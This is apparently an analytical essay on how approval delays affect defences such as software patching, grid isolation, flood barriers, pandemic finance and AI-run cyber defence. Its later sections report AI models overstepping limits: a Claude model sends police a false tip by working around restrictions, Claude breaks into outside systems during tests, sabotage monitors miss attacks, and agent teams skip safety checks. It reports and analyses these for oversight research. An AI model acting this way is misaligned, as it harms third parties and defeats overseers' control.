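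A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that the company's models are finding possible flaws faster than people are reviewing, reporting and patching them. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws, and it said that a lack of capacity was holding back reports of many others. It had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without outside review, for a total of 5,087 reports. Maintainers had released patches for 629.

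The backlogs of flaws awaiting review and flaws awaiting a patch are both growing. According to figures that a contributor posted to a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. In early October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of possible flaws at more than 29,000, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, there were almost 9,000 more to check, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

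Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, gives a lower count, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger that accompanies the dashboard. Since September the ledger had gained 15 fixes, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported the lower figure as the project's result.

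That figure should not be read as everything the project has achieved, because Anthropic's dashboard shows nearly three times as many patches. Garrity noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Some of those companies are releasing many more patches than before. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number. Customers have to do more work to test and install these additional patches.

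Even so, the 629 patches amount to only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported, and a maintainer's patch doesn't protect users until they install it.

Maintainers will find it hard to skip checking the AI's severity ratings, which often differ from their own. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws both had rated, Anthropic's Claude model called 91.5 per cent critical or high, while maintainers put only 51.3 per cent in those categories. A maintainer who trusted the AI's ratings would treat nearly every flaw as urgent.

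Sending unchecked reports saves Anthropic time but leaves maintainers to check them. In October it began offering open-source projects free scans that work this way. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes how the backlog has already led some programmes that accept reports of flaws, including curl's, to close.

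AI can also write the patches, but someone has to check those too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Few patches succeeded. Some fixed only part of the flaw, and others passed the tests without removing the cause. The success rate may be higher for simpler flaws, or with the newer models that have since replaced both of those tested. The results are still a reason to test a patch before installing it on a machine that people depend on.

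### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty update from a trusted company can do more damage than many attacks. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a small, faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its security software, to help Falcon recognise a type of attack. The file reached computers without customers having to approve it, as the fastest automatic patches do, though it was not itself a patch.

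The file made Falcon look for 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike explained in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) that its checks had missed the mismatch partly because earlier files had never needed the twenty-first piece.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Many of the computers crashed each time they restarted, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. This took days at some companies.

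Customers could already delay new versions of the main Falcon program until others had tried them, but that setting did not cover these smaller files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike now sends each of these files to a small group of computers first, watches for problems, and then either widens the release or withdraws it. Customers can also choose whether to receive new files early or late.

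If CrowdStrike had sent the file to only one computer in a hundred for the first two hours, and had still noticed the problem after 78 minutes, roughly 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging a sound file this way would have delayed it by two hours for the other 99 per cent.

Staging and testing take time, but that delay is separate from waiting for approval. A manager who approved the file without testing it would have let the fault through, whereas installing it on a single test computer would probably have caused a crash and revealed the fault. Instant approval is therefore safe only if a person or an automatic check has already tested the patch.

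### How much of the wait is for approval

Verizon's 43-day figure includes time lost to testing, scheduling, staff shortages and approval, without separating them. But the evidence points mainly to a shortage of staff time as the cause of the delay. Verizon's researchers said that organisations often have too many flaws to patch in the time available. The median organisation had 45 per cent more listed flaws to fix, and the median time to fix them rose by 34 per cent. That is roughly what would happen if the same number of people had to work through a longer list.

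Faster approval may save little time if the staff who install patches are already busy all day, because each patch only joins their queue sooner. CISA's directive is meant to help by changing the order of the queue, so that a few dangerous flaws are fixed first and most of the others wait.

Scheduled downtime makes the delay caused by approval harder to measure. A company might restart its servers every fourth Sunday and take two days to approve each patch. If patches arrive at random, 13 out of 14 will still be approved in time for the next restart, so approval does not delay them. The remaining one in 14 will miss that restart and wait another four weeks. The average oversight latency is therefore two days, although no single patch is delayed by two days. Even without an approval step, the average patch would wait 14 days for a restart.

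The company could avoid most of that wait by restarting its servers early for an urgent patch. Someone would usually have to approve the interruption, so for the most dangerous flaws, permission to interrupt the service may matter more than permission to install the patch. If staff are trying to follow CISA's advice to finish within 24 hours, a manager who takes a day to agree will use up all of that time.

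## Automatic triggers and authority granted in advance

A manager can give permission for an interruption months before anyone needs it. A person still makes the decision, but during working hours and with time to take advice. This shortens or removes the decision delay during an attack, but whoever sets the rule must decide beforehand how much evidence will justify each action.

### Deciding beforehand

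Decisions made in advance can take several forms, which differ mainly in what happens when nobody is paying attention. A machine trigger acts by itself, as the relays on the Texas grid do when the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz. It works even when the control room is empty, but it responds only to what its designers included in the condition.

A standing order lets staff act without asking permission, as ERCOT's operators did in 2021. Staff may notice something odd that no rule covers, but they have to be on duty and willing to act. If they expect to be blamed for a false alarm, they may call their manager anyway, and then the standing order saves no time.

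Under an objection rule, a machine announces an action and takes it after a fixed period unless someone stops it. Oversight latency therefore cannot exceed that period. Ordinary approval has no such limit, because the defence stays off until someone approves the request.

### When to act before confirmation

When an alarm goes off, the defender can act at once or wait for someone to confirm it. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true, *D* the damage that waiting would add if it is, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Waiting does no harm when the alarm is false, so its expected loss is *p* × *D*. The expected loss from acting at once is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The cost of acting on a true alarm drops out, because the defender would pay it after confirmation anyway. Acting at once is therefore better when

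*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*).

*D* includes only the damage added by waiting. If the check takes only a moment, or the attack has already done all the damage it can, *D* is close to zero and the defender has little reason to hurry, even if the attack is severe. If *C* is very small compared with *D*, the defender should act even on alarms that are probably false.

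When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. In a hypothetical company with 10,000 computers, an intruder breaks into one of them every 100 days on average. Security software checks each computer once a day, catches 99 per cent of break-ins and wrongly raises an alarm for only one clean computer in 10,000. In 100 days it makes a million checks, which produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 true ones, so *p* is just under 1 per cent.

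Suppose an intruder is certain to get beyond the first computer if staff take a day to check the alarm, and that this would cost the company $2 million. Then *p* × *D* is about $19,600. Isolating an office computer by mistake might cost $100 in lost work, so (1 − *p*) × *C* is about $99, and the company should isolate the computer at once even though the alarm will nearly always be false. Disconnecting the whole company for a day might cost $500,000, so (1 − *p*) × *C* is about $495,000, and the company should check the alarm first.

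Nobody knows *p* accurately for a new kind of attack, but a rough estimate is enough when the action is cheap. With these costs, isolating the office computer is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds about one in 20,000. It would still be worthwhile if the estimate of 1 per cent were a hundred times too high.

*C* is low mainly because staff can reconnect the computer. They still make their check, but only after the defence has acted, so it no longer causes a delay. If they have a backlog, the computer stays disconnected for longer and *C* rises. Nobody can undo an injection, which is one reason the 1976 vaccine programme needed its deliberation beforehand.

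### Isolating a computer first

The value of *D* depends on how fast intruders move. In 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average to get beyond their first foothold. CrowdStrike (2026) calls this a 65 per cent increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest intruder needed 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access.

CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, says AI is making attackers faster. Hutchins replies on MalwareTech that the company's own graph shows the times already falling before the first mass-market chatbot appeared in late 2022, and that there is little evidence that AI is the cause. He accepts the times, and thinks all of a company under attack, not just its security team, has less than 29 minutes to get from the first alert to containment. The table matches each step of the response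 he describes to a type of delay.

| Step | Who does it | Type of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Security software | Detection |
| Check that the alert is not false | Security operations centre | Detection |
| Declare an incident | Security operations centre | Detection |
| Review the incident and agree on a response | Other departments | Decision |
| Isolate machines and lock stolen accounts | Whoever controls the systems | Action |

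The 29 minutes also start when the intruder gets in, not when the alert appears, so a late alert leaves even less time.

Companies often leave out part of the last step because they hesitate to lock a stolen account and interrupt the person or program that uses it. Analysts may then wipe the computer that raised the alert while the intruder is already logged in to another one with the stolen password.

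For alerts that are rarely wrong, Hutchins would go straight from the first step to the last. His example is credential dumping, the theft of passwords left in a computer's memory, which employees hardly ever do by accident. He wants such an alert to immediately cut the computer off from the company's network and the internet, and to lock the account involved. Nearly all modern security software for office computers can already do this without AI. He calls the policy "shoot first, ask questions later", and argues that staff can always reconnect a computer but "can't un-ransom a network".

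Hutchins gives no false-alarm rates, but judging by the imaginary company, he may not need them for an ordinary office computer. Suppose that its intruders take 29 minutes on average to move on, and that these times follow an exponential distribution, which is an assumption and not CrowdStrike's finding. The chance that an intruder has already moved on is then about 3 per cent after one minute and 64 per cent after 30. The table compares acting at once with waiting for checks of different lengths, and also includes a server that costs $15,000 to isolate by mistake.

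| | Check takes 1 minute | Check takes 30 minutes | Check takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from waiting | $660 | $12,600 | $19,600 |
| Office computer ($100) | Act first | Act first | Act first |
| Server that takes orders ($15,000) | Check first | Check first | Act first |
| Whole company ($500,000) | Check first | Check first | Check first |

The company should isolate the office computer before checking the alarm, even if an analyst could check every alarm within a minute. It can leave the decision about the server to analysts if they can reliably check an alarm within half an hour. If nobody might look until the next day, the company could use an objection rule and isolate the server after five minutes unless someone has cleared the alarm. On these figures, that is still slightly better than leaving the server connected overnight.

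Hutchins does not want every alert to disconnect a computer. He describes companies that switch on every available alert and overwhelm their analysts with false ones, which gives a real intruder more time. If each of those alerts also disconnected a computer, work would stop constantly. The CrowdStrike outage showed how much harm one automatic change can do when it reaches millions of computers at once, so *C* has to include everything that a single fault in the trigger could disconnect. Isolating control systems is even more disruptive, which is why the Australian guidance attaches its triggers to stages.

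### The Maeslant Barrier

The Netherlands has given a much larger decision to a computer. The Maeslant Barrier protects Rotterdam from the North Sea with two floating doors, each 210 metres wide, which move out across a shipping channel, fill with water and sink. The barrier closes automatically when the forecast water level exceeds 3.0 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the national water agency. The agency keeps a team on hand that can intervene, but nobody has to approve the closure, so this is in effect an objection rule.

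The computer system, called BOS, first closed the barrier at its normal threshold on 21 December 2023. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 01:00 | BOS pages the operating team |
| About 03:00 | The team is in place; BOS expects to close the barrier at 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives an early warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping |
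| 18:30 | Signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The doors move out |
| About 21:30 | Both doors rest on the bottom |
| About 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

The team had about 19 hours to object between the page and the closure, and saw no reason to. Its supervision added no oversight latency because it took place during the preparations.

The reason for using a computer was therefore reliability rather than speed. CGI's *Intelligent decision and support system control flood barrier* explains that the responsible ministry thought manual control would make the barrier less reliable. CGI, which built BOS, says science has proved that people get one decision in 1,000 wrong, but no single rate could fit every kind of decision. A better reason to worry about human error here is lack of practice. The barrier had been in service for 26 years before this closure, but Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman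 point out in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* that it had closed only in tests or when its operator intervened.

Mistakes in a program that rarely runs can also go unnoticed for years. In *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) report that earlier researchers found discrepancies between one component of BOS and its specification. Beers and colleagues built a mathematical model of BesW, which works the pumps, valves and dock doors on orders from BOS. They found that when some pumps failed, its design allowed more pumps to run than the available electricity could power. Of the 40 properties they checked, 36 held immediately, some of the others needed changes to the model or the requirement, and one was fundamentally wrong. Rules set in advance need this kind of checking because people may not have time to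 correct them during a storm.

A needless closure would also cause problems. The December 2023 closure blocked ships for more than ten hours. By about 02:00 the water on the river side was higher than the sea, because the closed doors were also holding back the river.

### Venice's barrier stays down

Venice also has a movable barrier, called MOSE. Its 78 gates lie on the bottom of the lagoon's inlets and rise when compressed air pushes the water out of them. MOSE first protected the city in October 2020. On 8 December that year the gates stayed down, and the water reached 1.37 metres and flooded St Mark's Square, according to TerraDaily's *Venice under water as complex dam system fails to activate*.

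The managers of Venice's MOSE barrier already had a fixed threshold for raising the gates, a forecast of 130 centimetres, but earlier bulletins had predicted up to 120 (Daily Sabah, 2020). The gates take 30 minutes to rise, but the decision had to come 48 hours before the high water, partly because of shipping (Water News Europe, *Venice flooded again due to failing procedure*, 2020). ANSA's *MOSE raised after miscalculation led to Venice floods* (2020) reports that by the time the authorities realised the forecast was wrong, it was too late.

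The forecasters had warned that they might be wrong. Comune di Venezia's *Convocazione del tavolo tecnico per le previsioni di marea a Venezia* (2020), dated 7 December, predicted a tide of 120 to 130 centimetres at 15:10 the next day. It added that the weather systems were hard to predict even at short range and that the tide might exceed 130 centimetres. But the 48-hour deadline had already passed by 7 December.

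A computer like Rotterdam's would also have left Venice's gates down if it had followed Venice's rule, because the rule compared a single forecast figure with a fixed level and ignored how far the forecast might be out. The act-or-wait formula uses the chance of a flood instead. If a flood did nine times as much damage as a needless closure, for example, the managers should raise the gates whenever the chance of a flood exceeded 10 per cent.

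Venice could not raise its floodgates for every doubtful forecast. Mel (2021), in *Exploring the partial use of the Mo.S.E. system as effective adaptation*, notes that frequent closures harm the port, the fishing industry and the lagoon's water quality. The paper adds that the barrier, meant to guard against tides above 110 centimetres, was still in a testing phase without a specific management protocol. Eos' *For Venice's Floodgates to Work, Better Forecasts Are Needed* gives the example of a forecast of 105 centimetres, which would leave the gates down, followed by a tide of 115. A lower threshold would catch more floods, but small forecast errors would still matter.

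The barrier's managers could have called in a crew without committing to a closure. Jane Da Mosto, a campaigner for the city's preservation, blamed them and not the forecasters, and asked why they had not kept staff on standby (We are here Venice's *Venice stricken by floods in great barrier grief* (2020)). The forecasters were due to meet again at noon on 8 December, about three hours before the expected peak. With crews in place and ships warned, that would have left enough time to raise the gates, provided the new forecast was high enough to persuade the managers. In Rotterdam, BOS called out its team 19 hours ahead, but the port did not have to stop ships until the evening.

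### The pandemic bonds

A trigger can also be slower than a committee. After the Ebola crisis of 2014, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money quickly to the poorest countries during an outbreak. Part of the money came from bonds and similar contracts. Investors received regular payments, and lost some or all of their capital if an outbreak met conditions fixed in advance. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

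- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 per cent of the cases.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

COVID-19 first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020. The calculation needed data from that week and the next, so the report that released the money was dated 16 April. On 27 April a steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and by 30 September they had received all of it.

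Nobody had to decide whether the pandemic was serious enough. But the conditions required a wait of at least 84 days, then the calculation took 16 days, dividing the money took 11, and the transfers took up to 156. Bodo Ellmers of the Global Policy Forum complained that the scheme was meant to prevent pandemics but paid only once one was under way (Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in Covid-19 response* (2020)).

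The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62 per cent of reported cases when the outbreak met the last condition. In *The future of pandemic financing*, Meenan, a specialist at the Centre for Disaster Protection, answers that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe international crisis were clear much earlier. Meenan still sees some reasons for the growth condition. Early case counts are erratic, so waiting longer gives a steadier picture, and each extra condition lowers the price of the insurance by making a payout less likely. But each extra condition also gives the trigger another way to fail, and the bonds might easily have paid nothing if cases had followed a slightly different path.

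Felix Stein of the University of Edinburgh called the payouts "too expensive, too slow and too small" in Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. The complaint about expense looks the weakest in hindsight, since donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums and the countries received almost twice that. The complaint about speed is harder to answer. According to the Center for Global Development, WHO put the cost of an effective response during the 2014 Ebola outbreak at $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. A 12-week wait for better data is very expensive when *D* grows that fast.

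The facility also had a smaller cash fund, which a steering body could spend at its discretion. This fund paid out $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, and transferred the money within days of approval, which was quicker than the automatic rule.

### When the rule does not fit the event

The bonds paid nothing for the 2019 Ebola outbreak because they required 20 deaths in a neighbouring country, and almost all the deaths were in one country. The designers had prepared for an epidemic that crossed borders, much as Spain's automatic load shedding was built for a shortage of power and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. The discretionary fund provided money for the Ebola outbreak instead, which is a good argument for leaving someone the power to act when a trigger is not met.

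How often this will happen in computer security depends partly on how much AI-enabled attacks differ from past ones. Hutchins expects mostly faster versions of known techniques. He argues that even an intruder who uses an undiscovered software flaw has to do recognisable things afterwards, such as stealing passwords. If he is right, triggers based on past attacks will keep working. But if AI systems find very different routes to the same goals, the triggers will miss them, and companies may not find out until the damage is done.

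### Attackers who adapt to the trigger

Unlike a storm, an intruder can deliberately stay under a trigger's threshold. CrowdStrike reports that intruders now move through genuine accounts and cloud services, where they blend into normal activity. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password during office hours and copies a few files a day may never set off an alarm.

The defender can make the trigger more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. If the imaginary company's false alarms rose from one a day to ten, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be true, and the expected loss from waiting a day would fall to about $2,000 per alarm. Isolating an office computer for $100 would still be worthwhile, but isolating the server for $15,000 would not. Staff would also have to reconnect ten computers every day.

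Even so, a trigger that never goes off may be useful. If intruders must work slowly to avoid setting it off, the damage window gets longer and people have more time to notice them. Slowing intruders down does not help much against an attack that needs only one command, such as an order to open a circuit breaker.

An attacker who wants the defence to act is a more awkward problem. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so someone can lock out every administrator just by typing wrong passwords under their names. An intruder in a hospital could run a well-known password-stealing tool on its most important computers, and the security software would disconnect them. The alarm would be correct, but disconnecting the computers would cause the disruption the attacker wanted.

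The act-or-wait formula does not cover this case. It counts the harm done by the action only when the alarm is false, and the example relied on the assumption that false alarms hit computers at random. An attacker can choose the machines and the hour at which disconnection does the most harm. For computers that people urgently depend on, a milder automatic response may be safer, such as cutting the internet connection but keeping the network connections inside the building. A company also needs an emergency account that no automatic lock can affect, and must guard it well because an intruder who found it could use it too.

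Another protection is to limit how much the trigger may do alone. The company might let its software isolate 20 computers an hour and require a person's approval for any more. An attacker could then not use the software to shut down the whole company. But the attacker could set off 20 alarms on unimportant machines, then attack another while the software waited for approval. A person would again have to make decisions during the largest attacks, so someone with authority to lift the limit would have to be on duty at all hours.

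Where there is more time, an objection rule gives better protection. False water levels fed into the Maeslant Barrier's computer could close the channel to Rotterdam, but a team with 19 hours' warning could compare the readings with the weather and stop the closure. When an intruder may need only 27 seconds, nobody can make a similar check before the software acts. The harm from a deliberate false alarm then depends on how quickly staff can recognise it as false and reconnect the machines.

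## Letting AI systems make the decision

A fixed trigger responds only to conditions someone thought of beforehand. An AI system can read an unfamiliar alert, compare it with other evidence, and suggest or take an action that no rule covers. This might catch more attacks with fewer false alarms, but nobody has approved the action in advance, so the defence depends on the AI's judgement at the time.

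### Four ways to divide authority

People can keep different amounts of control over such a system. It may only give advice, leaving people to work out and issue the order. It may write a complete order that takes effect once a person approves it. It may act unless someone objects in time, or it may act at once and leave people to review what it did.

In an invented example, an AI system recognises an intruder in a company's network five minutes after the break-in. Staff need ten minutes to write an order to disconnect the right machines, and the AI needs one minute. A manager either takes five minutes to approve the order or has two minutes to object to it. Disconnecting the machines takes three minutes.

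| Arrangement | Detection | Writing the order | Approval or objection | Disconnection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, a human orders | 5 min | 10 min | 5 min | 3 min | 23 min |
| AI proposes, a human approves | 5 min | 1 min | 5 min | 3 min | 14 min |
| AI acts, a human can stop it | 5 min | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 11 min |
| AI acts, humans review afterwards | 5 min | 1 min | None | 3 min | 9 min |

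Letting the AI write the order while the manager still approves it saves nine minutes, the most of any single change. Removing the approval as well saves another five minutes. All four arrangements would stop an intruder who took 29 minutes to move to another system, the average in 2025, but none would stop the fastest, who took 27 seconds.

The manager's availability matters more than these small differences. If the manager is asleep and takes an hour to approve, the first two totals rise to 78 and 69 minutes, while the other two stay the same.

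In its own tests, Anthropic already lets software act before a person does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A mistaken block does little harm, because staff can run the test again.

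### Which delays AI can shorten

AI can speed up information work, such as spotting patterns, comparing options or drafting orders. The four defences involve different amounts of this work.

| Defence | Work that AI could speed up | Delays that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic stockpile | Combining air samples with reports of illness; drafting the request | Laboratory tests, the release decision, delivery and dispensing |
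| Influenza vaccine | Estimating spread and severity; planning production | Waiting for data on patients; growing, testing and bottling the vaccine |
| Grid isolation | Forecasting trouble; choosing which lines or links to cut | Starting power plants; obtaining a federal order where one is needed |
| Software patches | Finding, ranking and repairing flaws | Testing on real machines; waiting for a time to restart |

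Faster analysis does not help when the evidence does not exist yet. An AI that read an air sampler's result instantly still could not tell whether the anthrax spores were alive. In the spring of 2009, an AI would have had the same uncertain figures on the new influenza's severity as everyone else.

An earlier forecast from an AI system can make up for slow equipment, although AI cannot make a truck or a power plant faster. If a forecasting system had warned Spain's operators at 10:30 on the day of the blackout and they had immediately started their quickest thermal plant, the plant would have been ready at noon, half an hour before the collapse.

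Getting legal authority also takes time, however capable the AI is. The US energy secretary can give grid companies emergency orders only after the President signs a document authorizing it. An AI could draft that document in seconds, but the President would still have to decide whether to sign it. Congress could make the political choice to shorten this delay by delegating the power in advance.

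### The case for delegation

Some attacks finish before anyone can read the alert. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) therefore wants the United States to invest in defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like and contains threats before people know something is wrong. A model in a power grid's control systems could detect odd voltages before they damaged equipment. Another in an automated laboratory could halt an order for DNA that contained a toxin gene.

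Nouri points out that banks already use models that flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. But banks have an easier problem, because they see huge numbers of payments, customers soon complain about mistakes, and blocking a card by mistake does little harm. A grid company sees few real attacks to learn from, and disconnecting a substation by mistake could black out a town. The DNA example is closer to the banks' problem, since a laboratory that holds a harmless order by mistake can release it the next day. Nouri accepts that organisations will want proof before they rely on a defensive agent, and asks standards bodies, security agencies and industry to test such systems together.

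Otto and SammyDMartin, whose essay on offence and defence imagines a friendly AI opposing a hostile one, propose a more modest role for AI. It would help people make better and faster decisions without taking over the most important ones. In an emergency, the tools they propose would combine warnings from different sources, forecast how the attack might develop and suggest where to send people and equipment. Other tools would advise leaders on long-term choices, train experts quickly, or look for deals that companies and governments could accept.

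The dealmaking tools could help defenders reach agreement faster. If five electricity companies had to divide a power cut among themselves, an AI might find an acceptable split in a minute. Each company would still have to accept it, unless they had all agreed beforehand to be bound by the result.

Otto and SammyDMartin are unsure whether researchers on existential risk should work on these tools, because decision-makers will probably adopt anything that clearly helps them. They also warn that AI advice may be wrong or hard to explain and could weaken democratic control, and that a prominent mistake could turn the public against useful AI. In their story of a logistics AI that spreads through its partners' systems, the tools correctly identify the culprit. If the tools had identified the wrong system, the operators would have isolated the wrong servers just as efficiently.

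### Why defending is harder than attacking

Hutchins argues on MalwareTech that a defending AI has much more to consider than an attacking one. The attacker's AI only has to reach its goal, and it usually learns at once whether a step has worked. The defender's AI must work out where the intruder is, what they have taken, how to respond and whether the response worked. It must also avoid acting on false alarms, keep services running and obey the law.

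Hutchins estimates that a language model would take between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to assess attack data the length of his article. The actual time may be shorter, because he seems to use the speed at which models write, and they generally read much faster. Even his slowest estimate would leave most of the average intruder's 29 minutes.

The rest of the response is a bigger obstacle. According to Hutchins, many AI products for security teams do not speed up the clean-up after an alert. If the clean-up took 30 minutes, as he assumes, instead of the three minutes in the invented example, the four arrangements would take 36 to 50 minutes, and the average intruder would be faster than all of them. A company in that position should first give its security team the authority and tools to disconnect machines.

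Hutchins also calls reactive AI defence unproven, partly because he saw too few AI-run attacks to test it against. That reason will weaken as more attackers use AI. He suspects AI is currently better at attack because the leading laboratories have focused on finding software flaws, and he thinks more work on defence could narrow the gap.

Anthropic has published error rates for a related job, monitoring its own models for sabotage. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time, so repeating the check could have helped with at most 12. The testers designed these attacks specially, and the results come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced, so they should not be read as a current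 defender's error rate. They do show that the same software may keep missing an attack however often it checks. Giving the software more authority would not help in those cases, because it can't act on an attack it hasn't detected.

### Staying within instructions

A defending AI also has to respect the limits of its authority. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

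Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, nine days after that. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

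This was a test of a small model, not a trial of a security product, but it shows a weakness of reviewing an AI's actions afterwards. The action takes effect immediately, while the review may come months later. People would notice some of a defending AI's mistakes before the review, because an employee whose computer stopped working would complain. Other mistakes, such as wrongly leaving a connection open or deleting a useful record, might draw no complaints.

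The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company says the cases had minimal real-world effect, and most involved a model working around a restriction when it could not complete its task. This is a good reason to limit a defending AI through its access rights as well as its instructions. For example, an AI that must never disconnect a hospital's intensive care unit should not have an account with permission to do so.

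Reviewing an AI's past actions can also fail if people don't search all the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of tests in which models might have reached the internet. The search found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, staff noticed that it had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and found no other case as severe. AI made a review of that size possible, but the January case had already gone unnoticed for about seven months.

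In all four cases, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. A defending AI could make a similar error if it believed a real emergency was a drill.

Outside reviewers may see too little to find such mistakes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

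A review of this kind can test a developer's reasoning, but it is unlikely to reveal an incident the developer missed. Anthropic noticed the overlooked records behind the January case while gathering material to share with METR. A company choosing a defending AI should therefore want outside evaluators to examine records of what the system has done, as well as the developer's account.

### Teams of AI agents

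A company might divide the defence among several AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks). One could sort alerts, another could isolate computers and a third could lock accounts. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team like this can behave less safely than one agent built on the same model.

In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them. A defending AI makes a similar choice when it decides how readily to disconnect a computer, since a cautious setting misses fewer attacks but interrupts more work.

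The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's programs caught on average about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a more capable model did not always have a larger gap. In a task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other four models.

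Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between teams and single agents, but they explained the results of the news task less well.

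Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, and to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any agent's work. This brought all the teams back to roughly the single agent's level on the sepsis task.

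The experiments used only Claude models, and none of the tasks was a cyberattack. Still, companies staffed by people have a similar problem when a security team spots an intruder but other departments control the response. Replacing each department with an AI agent would make the handovers faster, but it would not make anyone responsible for the result.

### When approval is a formality

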